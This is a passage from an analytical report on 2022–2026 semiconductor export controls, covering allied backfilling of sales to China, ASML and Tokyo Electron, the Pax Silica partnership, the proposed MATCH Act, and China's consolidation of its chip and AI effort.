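The lists also grew. Washington listed the memory maker YMTC in December 2022, for example, so a Japanese company that went on selling it the same tools would appear to have sharply increased its sales to restricted customers. The whole Chinese market was growing as well. Such customers' share of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's Chinese revenue rose by half, which means that their total Chinese revenue must have at least doubled. (McGuire's testimony mistakenly gives 50% as the growth in that total.)

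Chinese buyers may also have chosen to avoid American suppliers. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that broad unilateral controls made these buyers doubt that American companies were reliable. That doubt may explain some of the sales that moved to Japan.

American companies were still selling to China. Two of the American toolmakers earned 20% of their 2024 revenue from customers that Washington had listed by February 2025, including sales made before the listing. ASML and Tokyo Electron earned 19% from the same group. Lam's sales to this group rose from $1.7 billion in 2023 to $3.7 billion in 2024, even though its sales to companies already on a list fell by $900 million. The committee suspects that some of the new customers were stand-ins for the old ones.

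The American government also allowed some sales. One toolmaker applied for 196 licenses to supply SMIC or its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. The Bureau approved 110, probably for older equipment, and denied 22. American toolmakers also moved much of their production abroad. CSIS compared their sales to China with China-bound equipment exports from the United States. The ratio rose from 1.6 in 2021 to 3.1 in 2024, which suggests that by then about two thirds of the tools shipped from other countries. Shipping from abroad was often a legal way around American controls before Washington tightened its extraterritorial rules.

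Backfilling may also have been easing when Kessler complained. In the committee's data for early 2025, ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to listed companies were slightly below their 2024 level but still above their 2022 level. A few months of data aren't enough to tell a change of policy from late deliveries.

### The machines that stayed legal

Backfilling does not cover what may be the biggest gap in the allied controls, which is that ASML continued to sell some of its immersion machines to China.

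| Year | Share going to China |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 45% |
| 2024 | 70% |

McGuire puts the 2024 total at 90 machines, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022.

The Dutch rule of 2023 stopped Chinese orders for the models it covered, with those for the NXT:2050i and 2100i falling to zero in 2024. But orders for the 1980i, which can make 7-nanometer chips, though slowly and with more waste, nearly tripled that year. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its controls, so ASML needed a Dutch license to export the 1980i. The government can grant such licenses, and in November 2025 McGuire still described machines of this kind as permitted exports.

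The next gap is in servicing. American companies stopped maintaining equipment at advanced Chinese factories, on site and remotely, after October 2022. Allied companies mostly continued, and McGuire says they kept staff at SMIC and Huawei facilities. By the time of the testimony, the delay in servicing controls was at least 37 months. Van Gerven suggests that servicing may be what Kessler had in mind.

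This gap may matter more than another year's sales. Only ASML can do the specialized maintenance its immersion machines need, and CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, estimates that China's fleet would deteriorate significantly within a year without it. One of the seven repair centers that ASML highlighted in its 2024 annual report is in China. ASML also asked Washington for licenses to send items to two restricted chipmakers, SwaySure and SiEn, but the House committee found no license that the Bureau had approved. However, ASML can do much of this work from the Netherlands without applying for a US license.

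### South Korea, Taiwan and Germany

South Korea and Taiwan stayed outside the 2023 deal, although both were important to it. Their chipmakers own factories in China that rely on American tools. Soon after the October 2022 rules, the Commerce Department let these companies keep buying equipment for one year, so they depended on its goodwill for renewals.

Taiwan publicly promised to support enforcement of the American extraterritorial rule, and it separately restricts its citizens and companies from helping China's chip industry. South Korea has often used a law protecting industrial technology to stop companies from transferring know-how to China. It does this mainly to protect Korean companies from competition, so these restrictions are weak evidence of cooperation with the United States. In December 2024 the American rule covered Korean tools and high-bandwidth memory whether or not South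 Korea agreed.

Germany makes few complete chipmaking tools, but ASML couldn't build its machines without lenses and mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss SMT, which is why CSIS wanted Germany in the agreement. McGuire found that allies still restricted only components specially designed for tools already under country-wide control, so Chinese toolmakers could keep buying many other foreign parts.

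### Which steps look voluntary

The table applies the measures to the main Dutch and Japanese steps and to two American restrictions that neither country fully matched. McGuire considers the Dutch and Japanese country-wide lists aligned with the American one, though all three share some omissions, so most differences in scope lie outside those lists.

| Step | Delay | Scope | Backfilling or continued sales | Threat |
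|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's rule, July 2023 | 9½ months | 23 types of tool, no default refusal | Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion to listed companies in 2024 | None known |
| Dutch rule, September 2023 | Almost 11 months | Best immersion machines, some deposition tools | Orders moved to the older 1980i | None known |
| Dutch extension, September 2024 | Almost 10 months | NXT:1970i and 1980i | Sales still possible under license | American rule already applied |
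| Dutch extension, April 2025 | 4 months after the December 2024 rule | Some measuring and inspection tools | Not known | Possible loss of exemption |
| Denying all tools to advanced Chinese factories | At least 37 months | Only certain tools | Allied sales continued | Open threat in June 2025 |
| Ending servicing at those factories | At least 37 months | Very little | Allied staff stayed | Open threat in June 2025 |

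Japan's rule and the first Dutch rule are the best evidence for the within-bloc prediction. In the year before October 2022, the allies added a few chip technologies to their controls through the usual multilateral channels. In the year after, Japan and the Netherlands went beyond those channels and restricted some of their own companies' most advanced products. They did this with no known threat from the United States and despite a fairly explicit one from China, whose ambassador to the Netherlands warned that going along with the American controls would have consequences.

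That judgment depends on a gap in the record, because the negotiations were secret. Washington had shown in October 2022 how far it was willing to extend its law over foreign products, and Dutch officials could infer that it might do the same to theirs. Rivalry with China may also not have been the only reason for goodwill. CSIS observed that America's response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised Dutch and European confidence in Washington.

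None of the later steps looks clearly voluntary. The April 2025 extension was quick, but the Netherlands had an exemption to protect at the time. The allies did little in more than three years to restrict servicing and ordinary tools for advanced factories, which counts against the prediction.

The pressure also grew, from no known threat in 2023 to an open one in 2025. This doesn't necessarily count against the prediction, because an ally as committed as it had been in 2023 could have needed more pressure by 2025. The sales at stake had changed, and by 2024 China accounted for as much as 44% of Tokyo Electron's revenue and 36% of ASML's, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). Washington was also asking for different things, such as limits on older machines and repairs, and it was harder to see how these would help the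 allies' own security.

In November 2025 McGuire recommended that the Commerce Department suspend the exemptions for all 33 countries until each had fully matched the American rules.

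## Checking allied cooperation in 2026, from Pax Silica to the MATCH Act

In December 2025, a month after McGuire recommended more pressure on the allies, the State Department offered them a partnership called Pax Silica, which covers the AI supply chain from minerals and energy to chip factories. They could join without giving up any sales. Four months later, a group of senators introduced the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to match American export controls on chipmaking tools, after which Washington would impose the controls itself. The Netherlands has joined Pax Silica but is trying hard to stop the bill.

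### What Pax Silica asks of its members

Seven countries signed Pax Silica's founding declaration: the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, according to Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies*. The State Department said the group would reduce "coercive dependencies" (reliance on supplies that another country could cut off to get its way), protect the materials and capabilities that AI depends on, and help "aligned nations" use AI at scale. The Department denied that the aim was to isolate anyone, though Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) describes the aim as reducing dependence on China.

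Pax Silica's membership grew quickly. India signed early in 2026, and commentators disagreed about what it had joined, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank. Some thought Pax Silica was a club of chip suppliers that could cut off outsiders, while the State Department had always presented it as more about AI than semiconductors. Nine more parties signed at a summit in Washington in June, according to Jewish Insider, or ten according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The total was then 24, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

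Very little binds these members. The declaration is a political statement, not a treaty, so a country can sign it and keep selling chipmaking tools to China. Pax Pass, one of the projects announced in June, is for partners that ship valuable AI products through Panama. MLex reports that nearly three dozen countries also signed a separate declaration favoring pro-growth AI policies over strict regulation, which would mean a change of policy only for governments that were planning strict regulation.

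Many members also have their own reasons to want safer supplies. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) points out that European companies suffered too when China restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American trade measures. China also blocked exports of chips made by Nexperia, a Dutch company with a large Chinese factory, and carmakers around the world ran short within weeks. A country that had experienced this would look for other suppliers even if it had no interest in helping the United States compete with China.

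In the token games described earlier, this would be a contribution that required little sacrifice and mostly benefited the contributor. Pax Silica's growth is therefore weak evidence for the within-bloc prediction, which is about help that members would otherwise be tempted to leave to others. It does show that American allies were still willing to join an American project in 2026, after a year of tariffs and threats.

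### Why the Dutch signed while fighting the bill

The Netherlands attended the launch of Pax Silica but didn't sign until June 23, 2026, according to *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said the Dutch had waited so they could join alongside their European partners. The European Commission signed for the EU the same day and, in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), promised better coordination among "trusted allies" and new opportunities for European business.

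Sjoerdsma was in Washington mainly to argue against the MATCH Act. Gore-Langton reports that the Dutch cabinet hoped to present itself as a reliable partner on technological security and so convince Congress that the existing restrictions on ASML were enough. Signing was therefore partly a response to the bill. The Dutch might well have joined with the rest of the EU anyway, but we can't tell, so under this test's rules their signature doesn't count for or against the within-bloc prediction.

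Relations were already tense. A few days earlier, ASML had denied an American accusation that one of its most advanced machines had reached China. Nobody has published evidence for the accusation. The Dutch were also trying to depend less on the United States as well as on China. In May their government had blocked an American takeover of Solvinity, which runs the country's DigiD login system, because it feared that American law could be used to obtain Dutch data.

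### What the MATCH Act would do

The U.S. Senate text of April 2026 sets a timetable that starts when the bill becomes law:

- By day 60, the Commerce and State Departments list the tools and factories to be covered.
- By day 90, they brief Congress on their talks with allies, including any incentives that might persuade them.
- By day 150, the Commerce Department applies the controls to American-made tools, and both departments certify whether each allied supplier has matched them.
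- If an ally hasn't, the Commerce Department extends American controls to that country's exports and servicing.

The departments could postpone an ally's deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally is taking verifiable steps to comply, giving it at most about eight months in total. Japan took nine and a half months to follow the October 2022 rules and the Netherlands took almost eleven, so the bill would require faster action than either country managed when it was fairly willing.

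The minimum list of tools includes every deep ultraviolet immersion machine and certain equipment for etching and for depositing metals. The departments would add any other tool that Chinese companies can't yet make well enough or in large enough quantities. The bill defines "large enough" as 75% of the demand from China and the other countries on the American list of adversaries.

The MATCH Act's rules for particular buyers are even broader. The October 2022 controls still let American companies supply SMIC's older factories, but the act would cut off every factory belonging to SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei, ChangXin Memory or Yangtze Memory, whatever it makes. It would also cover all Chinese toolmakers, and any company with a joint venture or research agreement with one of these firms. Foreign companies' existing factories in China would be exempt from the country-wide controls, which matters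 a good deal to South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers.

"Servicing" includes repairs, software updates, training and remote advice. An ASML engineer in the Netherlands who helped SMIC fix a machine over a video call would need a license, and the policy would be to refuse it.

If an ally later adopted equivalent rules, the Commerce Department could lift the American controls on that ally's exports. If the ally then weakened its rules, the Department would have to restore the controls within 60 days.

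The bill would enforce its restrictions through the Foreign Direct Product Rule. A company that broke the rule could face fines, seizure of its assets and the loss of American technology, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. ASML makes the light sources for its machines in California, so losing American technology would threaten all its sales, not just the fifth that go to China. A penalty that large would make almost any company stop selling to China, whatever it or its government thought of the restrictions.

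The Senate text also calls a diplomatic agreement with positive incentives the "best and most sustainable path to alignment". The House text opens with a nearly identical statement but omits that line. Neither version guarantees incentives, since even the Senate's only requires officials to describe some.

### Where the bill stands

By June the bill had cleared one committee but had not passed either chamber. Its supporters then turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets American military policy. Congress passes one every year, so lawmakers often attach measures that might fail on their own. The House passed its version in July while the Senate's was stalled, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026).

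Reiners writes that until November the MATCH Act looked unlikely to become law. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had been perhaps the most influential advocate in Washington for a softer line on China. The Megaspeed scandal, over the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China through Singapore, weakened him and gave supporters of tighter controls new momentum, which increased the pressure on ASML.

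On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed for the first time a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). His committee has had the MATCH Act since April.

As of December 5, the act is not law. 葉 (2026) reports in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* that the act's supporters are trying to put it into the final defense bill, which Congress aims to vote on before its year-end recess. The wording may change before then. If the act became law unchanged on December 31, the allies would have until May 30, 2027, or August 28 with the extension.

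Even if the bill became law, the White House would still have some choice in how to apply it. The two departments would decide whether an ally's rules had "the same practical effect" as American ones, so a president who wanted good relations with Xi could accept a fairly loose Dutch rule. Reiners expects Trump to have room to hold back the toughest provisions, but notes that ASML would still be at risk if Trump changed his mind or a new president took office.

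### The European case against it

The Dutch government told reporters in mid-November that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners. On November 25, the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing that the Dutch wanted to stop the bill from passing, according to The News International's *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill* (2026). The next day, Sjoerdsma told parliament that even if it passed, "we will seek to prevent it from taking effect", Xinhua reported.

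The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" in Paris on December 2. He plans to raise it at the G20 summit in Miami, according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* that relies on Reuters for these remarks. On December 4 he announced the direct appeal to Congress, which *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (The Hague Insider, 2026) describes as a step up in the Dutch campaign.

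Part of the Dutch argument is that one country should not make rules for another. Berendsen and Jetten both raised this objection, and would presumably do so even if they liked the rules. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) emphasizes these remarks heavily, as expected of a Chinese state outlet, but they are consistent with what the ministers said elsewhere.

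The other part is about cost. *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) reports the argument that the bill would hurt European industry. Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales could be at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). JPMorgan, cited by 葉, estimates that the controls would reduce ASML's expected 2028 revenue by 10%. That is about half of China's current share of revenue, perhaps because other customers would buy some of the machines or because JPMorgan already expected Chinese sales to shrink. According to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), ASML repeated that a blockade would push China to develop its own tools faster.

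Gore-Langton also warns that a halt to maintenance could cause shortages like those of the Nexperia dispute, because many Chinese factories make ordinary chips for customers around the world. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, sees the decay of Chinese equipment as the bill's main benefit. It expects Huawei's existing machines to become obsolete within a few years without servicing. Both could be right, because the bill would cut off SMIC's and Hua Hong's older factories along with those that make AI chips.

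The Dutch gained wider support on November 30, when Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed them at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany had an interest in the matter because two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. Emmanuel Macron later said, without naming the United States, that Europe must show solidarity with a member under economic pressure. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reports that the European Commission was already weighing retaliation.

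In Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026), the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, says "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed" and offers closer coordination "on an equal footing". He also insists that European controls are effective and that there is "no leakage". This is true only in the narrow sense that nobody has published evidence of any large illegal leak from ASML. Most of what worries American lawmakers was legal. In 2024, 70% of ASML's immersion machines went to China because Dutch rules allowed it.

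### How much do the allies want what Washington wants?

The EU says it shares the American aim, which it describes as common security, but warns against coercion (dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026)). Reiners is more skeptical, arguing that European governments have become tougher on China mainly to protect their industries from Chinese overcapacity and to rely less on Chinese supplies. On this view, Europe does not aim to weaken China's AI companies and even benefits from having Chinese models as an alternative to American ones.

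This would explain why the Dutch joined Pax Silica but are fighting the MATCH Act. They want the safer supplies that Pax Silica offers, but they may put much less value on slowing Chinese AI, which the MATCH Act would have them pay for. In the earlier example with three toolmaking countries, the value of denial to the Dutch would be nearer 1 than 4, so they could refuse without free riding.

But it can't be zero, because the Dutch gave up sales of ASML's best immersion machines in 2023 with no known American threat. They may think that this was enough, and that each further restriction costs more and achieves less. Sjoerdsma's complaint that the bill covers tools that can't make AI chips fits this view, as does the offer of closer coordination.

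Japan is harder to judge. 葉 notes that Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon face the same rules as ASML. Japan signed Pax Silica at the start, but it is not known whether its government would match the American controls if nobody threatened it. The public opposition has been mainly European. Japan's silence could mean that it agrees, or that it prefers to bargain in private and let the Dutch take the risks.

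### The sponsors' reply on backfilling

The bill's supporters say the allies have had enough time to align their rules with America's. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) argues that China has exploited the gap between American and allied rules to import hundreds of immersion machines, and that Dutch engineers keep them running. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) says uniform controls would serve "our collective national security". The Senate Democrats' announcement presents the bill as a way to level the playing field for American companies.

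Fairness to American companies and security against China are separate arguments. The sales figures for 2022 to 2024 give some support to the fairness argument for Tokyo Electron. But ASML's immersion machines have no American rival, so the argument for stopping their sale has to be about security.

When Europeans complained about the bill, the White House told them that it was an initiative of Congress, according to a senior European official whom 葉 quotes. That may be true, but saying so also lets the administration benefit from the threat without making it, and makes it harder for a Dutch minister to offer the White House a compromise.

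### What the United States has gone on selling

While Congress was pressing the Dutch over chipmaking machines, the administration was allowing American companies to sell China better chips. In April 2025, it had required a license for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. That summer it agreed to let sales resume in exchange for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% cut. In January, the Commerce Department issued a rule that it would consider such sales case by case instead of presuming refusal.

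One can defend both this policy and the MATCH Act by arguing that the United States should sell China chips but not the machines that make them. A chip provides computing power for a few years, while a chipmaking machine can produce new chips for decades. The argument also holds that Chinese developers have less reason to help Huawei improve its chips if they can buy good American ones. But China has bought few H200s so far, so the policy has had little chance to have that effect.

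To an ally, though, the policy looks convenient for Washington, which earns money from Nvidia's sales to China while asking the Netherlands to give up ASML's. In the public goods games, people who had given more than their teammates tended to give less in the next round. A Dutch minister who thinks the Americans are making exceptions for themselves has a similar reason to hold back, even if the minister agrees that denying China the technology is worthwhile.

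Many in Congress dislike the exceptions too. In July, Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the defense bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The House version of the act, introduced in December 2025, would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. Congress may therefore use the same defense bill to restrict both the allies and the president.

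The administration tightened its chip controls in November. Chinese companies had been getting around them by renting computing power from data centers in other countries, so the chips never entered China. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that a new rule requires a license for advanced chips in any data center that supplies Chinese companies with significant computing power. The rule took effect on November 19, the day of the Shenzhen summit.

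This rule restrains American companies, because Nvidia may sell fewer chips to such data centers. But it also governs what foreign companies can do with chips they have already bought. Washington had spent the year recruiting partners for a secure AI supply chain, but still chose to close this gap with an extraterritorial rule.

### Sharing tests and models

Allies can also cooperate by sharing something useful, such as methods for testing whether an AI model is dangerous. A government that develops a good test loses nothing when another government uses it, so this kind of cooperation should be easier than denial, where each country gives up sales.

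The main arrangement is a network of government institutes that study advanced AI. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The British and American institutes jointly tested some American companies' models before release. The Netherlands belongs to the network through the EU, but Taiwan and China are not members.

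The network survived a change of president in Washington. In 2025 the American institute dropped "safety" from its name and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That December the network also changed its name, which now refers to measurement, evaluation and science. The new names suit an administration that dislikes regulation, and may have helped keep the United States involved. The network's membership is weak evidence about 2026, because it dates from before the year began and because testing AI is useful with or without a rival.

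Access to the best American models is more valuable, and allies can't take it for granted. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, a leading American AI company, to withdraw its two most advanced models. It allowed them back on July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an article in Lawfare.

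The Pax Silica summit took place in the middle of those 19 days. Delegates were joining a partnership that promises to help aligned countries use AI at scale, while an American order kept two of the most capable models off the market. Any foreign company or ministry that relied on these models had to find a substitute at short notice. Although the order was brief and wasn't aimed at allies, it gave them a practical reason to keep other suppliers, possibly including the Chinese developers whose models anyone can download.

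### Scoring the year

The table compares the position at the end of 2025 with that of early December 2026.

| Measure | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in ending servicing at advanced Chinese factories | More than three years | Almost 50 months |
| Scope of Dutch and Japanese controls | Country-wide lists close to the American one, very little on servicing | No known addition |
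| Backfilling | Allied sales to listed companies slightly below their 2024 level in early 2025 | No comparable figures |
| Threat | American official threatened unilateral action | Bill with a 150-day deadline |

The expected fall in China's share of ASML's sales in 2026 isn't good evidence of less backfilling, because the share would also fall if ASML sold more machines elsewhere.

On these measures, cooperation on export controls did not change while the American threat grew. This would be clear evidence against the within-bloc prediction if rivalry had been rising. But the year began just after the trade truce of autumn 2025, and the administration then approved sales of better chips to China. The prediction says allies will become less willing to make sacrifices when rivalry eases, and the Dutch behaved roughly this way.

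The prediction does not fit these events very well. The allies had resisted American requests on servicing for three years before the truce, so we can't attribute their reluctance to it. Pax Silica also more than tripled its membership in the same period, although joining required so little that this growth is weaker evidence of cooperation than it appears.

The November rule on rented computing power increased the rivalry again, and the twelve months for measuring its effect end in November 2027. If the MATCH Act becomes law this month, both of its possible deadlines for the allies will fall within that period. Any new Dutch or Japanese controls before then would follow an explicit threat, so they couldn't show whether the allies had become more willing to cooperate.

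## Checking whether China has consolidated its AI effort

Beijing can give orders inside its own bloc, whereas Washington can only press the Dutch government to cooperate. Beijing appoints provincial leaders, controls the largest banks and can stop a company from selling itself to foreigners. Chinese companies that pool their efforts may therefore be following orders, but they may also be turning to one another because American rules have left them no other suppliers.

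### The whole-nation system

Chinese officials use the term "whole-nation system" for concentrating the country's resources on a few goals. An article published by the Washington International Trade Association traces the idea to the late 1960s and early 1970s, when China developed nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles within a few years despite having lost Soviet help. The current version leaves more to the market because chips have to be good and cheap enough for many customers, while a weapons program has a single customer who will pay almost any price. Jamestown's *How Xi's 'New National System' Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment* describes companies as helping to make national strategy as well as carrying it out.

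In March 2023, the Communist Party created a Central Science and Technology Commission to oversee the system. The commission sets science policy and coordinates the agencies that carry it out, according to Asia Society, an American nonprofit. Zheng reported in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology* that the commission's head is Ding, a vice-premier who sits on the party's top committee. IGCC (2025), a research institute at the University of California, thinks the new arrangement is almost a return to the party-led apparatus of the Cold War.

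The South China Morning Post's *China’s Communist Party to take science and tech reins* presents the commission as part of a plan to counter American containment. The timing fits, since the party acted five months after the October 2022 chip controls. This is the clearest case of China centralizing direction after rivalry increased, but the party ordered it. A new top-level body also doesn't guarantee that the agencies below it will cooperate. Groenewegen-Lau (2024) argues in *Whole-of-Nation Innovation* that the Chinese state struggles to integrate the country's innovation resources.

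The party's October 2025 recommendations for the current five-year plan (2026–2030) call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, basic software and several other fields. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that the industry ministry wants China to have 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030, with $532 billion of investment over five years. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second.) Companies and cities could reach these totals without sharing anything.

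### The chip funds

China pools money for chips mainly through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, which buys stakes in chip companies. The government has raised money for it three times.

| Round | Date | Size (billion yuan) | Increase on the previous round |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | September 2014 | 138.7 | – |
| Second | October 2019 | 204.2 | 47% |
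| Third | May 2024 | 344 (about $47.5 billion) | 69% |

The third round is by far the largest, but the fund was already growing. Another 47% increase would have brought the third round to about 300 billion yuan. Only the remaining 44 billion, an eighth of the total, exceeds the earlier pace, and two increases are too few to establish a pace with any confidence.

In the third round, China's six largest state banks provided 114 billion yuan, a third of the total. The government controls these banks, so their money is weak evidence of voluntary cooperation.

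The earlier rounds hadn't prevented waste. Wuhan Hongxin, a company that planned to spend 128 billion yuan on an advanced chip factory, ran out of money without producing a chip, and the local government took it over in 2020. In mid-2022, Chinese authorities opened corruption investigations into the Big Fund's president and several people who had managed its investments. The party therefore had a domestic reason to centralize control in March 2023, separate from the American rules.

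### Huawei and its suppliers

Huawei, which designs the Ascend AI chips, is the company closest to organizing a national chip industry. In 2019, the year the United States put it on the Entity List, Huawei set up an investment firm called Hubble, which has since bought stakes in dozens of Chinese chip suppliers. It also works closely with SiCarrier, a state-backed toolmaker in Shenzhen. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, reportedly told Xi in February 2025 that Huawei was leading more than 2,000 companies in an effort to make China over 70% self-sufficient in chips by 2028.

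The effort to build an EUV machine goes further. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype early that year. It could generate extreme ultraviolet light but hadn't yet made working chips. Huawei coordinated a network of companies and state research institutes across the country, involving thousands of engineers. This is full consolidation, because organizations that could have worked separately are building one machine together. But it is also a state project, which Reuters described as the result of six years of government work, so it would have begun around 2019.

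Chip design is far less unified. Cambricon, Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Enflame all sell AI chips, and Alibaba and Baidu design their own. Developers often have to rework their code to move from one company's chips to another's, so the country duplicates a good deal of effort. Alibaba also has a commercial reason to avoid Huawei's Ascend chips, since the two companies compete in cloud computing.

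Some companies have tried to reduce the duplication. In July 2025, the model developer StepFun formed an alliance with Huawei, Biren, Enflame and other chip companies to make models and Chinese chips work better together. As far as anyone knows, the members joined voluntarily. They continued to sell competing products.

### Why DeepSeek works with Huawei

A stronger example is the partnership between Huawei and DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers. On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the system already handles substantial user traffic on Ascend 950 hardware. During a two-hour sample, half of the requests began receiving an answer within 277 milliseconds, even though requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (words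 or parts of words). Most of that input was already cached, so the chips didn't have to process it from scratch. These figures describe how the system serves users, and don't show that DeepSeek can train its best models on Ascend chips.

Each company had something to gain from the partnership. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) points out that Huawei has no leading AI lab of its own to prove its chips on, while DeepSeek can't buy all the computing power it needs. An invented example shows why such a partnership is hard to interpret. Suppose an Nvidia chip does work worth 10 to a developer, and a Huawei chip at the same price does work worth 7. Each purchase of a Huawei chip also helps Huawei improve, and that improvement is worth 5 in total to other Chinese companies.

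- If both chips are for sale and the developer buys Huawei's, it gives up 3 so that others can gain 5. This is voluntary cooperation.
- If officials impose a penalty of 4 for buying Nvidia's chip, that chip is worth only 6, so the developer buys Huawei's out of self-interest.
- If no Nvidia chip is for sale, the developer buys Huawei's because it has no alternative.

Huawei's sales figures would be the same in each case.

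DeepSeek's decision seems to have involved all of these motives. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend chips after the success of its R1 model that January. DeepSeek failed to train a successor on them, even with Huawei engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia's chips for training. American rules limited its access to Nvidia's chips, which gave it another reason to make Ascend work.

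Publishing the software is better evidence of a voluntary contribution, because no known order required DeepSeek to give it away. Other companies with Ascend chips can now use it without repeating the work. DeepSeek should benefit too if gaining customers encourages Huawei to improve the chips. The software also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so DeepSeek hasn't tied itself to Huawei.

DeepSeek has reportedly helped a foreign chipmaker in a similar way. *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, recounts the AI entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee's story that Nvidia's Jensen Huang visited DeepSeek to consult its engineers, who suggested changes to the design of Nvidia's chips. The commentary dates this to around 2024. A company that wants its models to run faster has reason to help whoever makes its chips, even if it has no national purpose in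 mind.

Anyone may use DeepSeek's software, so it doesn't fit the definition of parochial cooperation well. But most of the people with Ascend chips to run it are in China.

### Steering buyers away from Nvidia

Beijing did not leave the choice of chips entirely to the buyers. According to press reports from 2025, Chinese officials took increasingly firm steps:

- In August, they urged companies to avoid Nvidia's H20, especially for government work.
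- In September, the internet regulator told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D.
- In November, the government barred foreign AI chips from new data centers that receive state money. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any they had installed.

Local governments also offered to cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centers that used Chinese chips, after companies complained that these chips consumed more power. The subsidy resembles the experimental contests that made contributing free or nearly free. It encourages companies to buy Chinese chips, but it also makes their purchases weaker evidence of how much they would sacrifice for a common supply.

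Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. He was arguing against American export controls and had reason to make the loss sound complete. Chinese companies still had Nvidia chips bought earlier, and some used additional Nvidia chips abroad.

Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained some of their latest models on Nvidia chips rented in Southeast Asia. They would have had less reason to go abroad if they had been eager to sacrifice performance to support a Chinese chip industry. But they may also have gone because Huawei couldn't supply enough chips at home. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

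The November 2026 US rule restricts this kind of renting. If Chinese developers move more work to Ascend chips over the next year, scarcity will be the obvious explanation.

### Ninety data centers in one city

China's computing capacity is spread among many owners. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 1,000 data centers run by over 60 operators, with a combined power capacity above 24 gigawatts. The largest cloud company rents about a fifth of the national total.

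Much of the construction is in Inner Mongolia, which has cheap land and plenty of wind power. The region's computing capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years, according to Xinhua's *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (闫, 2026). China Money Network's *China’s Data Center Boom* (2026) reports that nearly 90 data centers are planned for one city there, Ulanqab, but also mentions doubts about how well such remote sites work and whether government-led projects can last.

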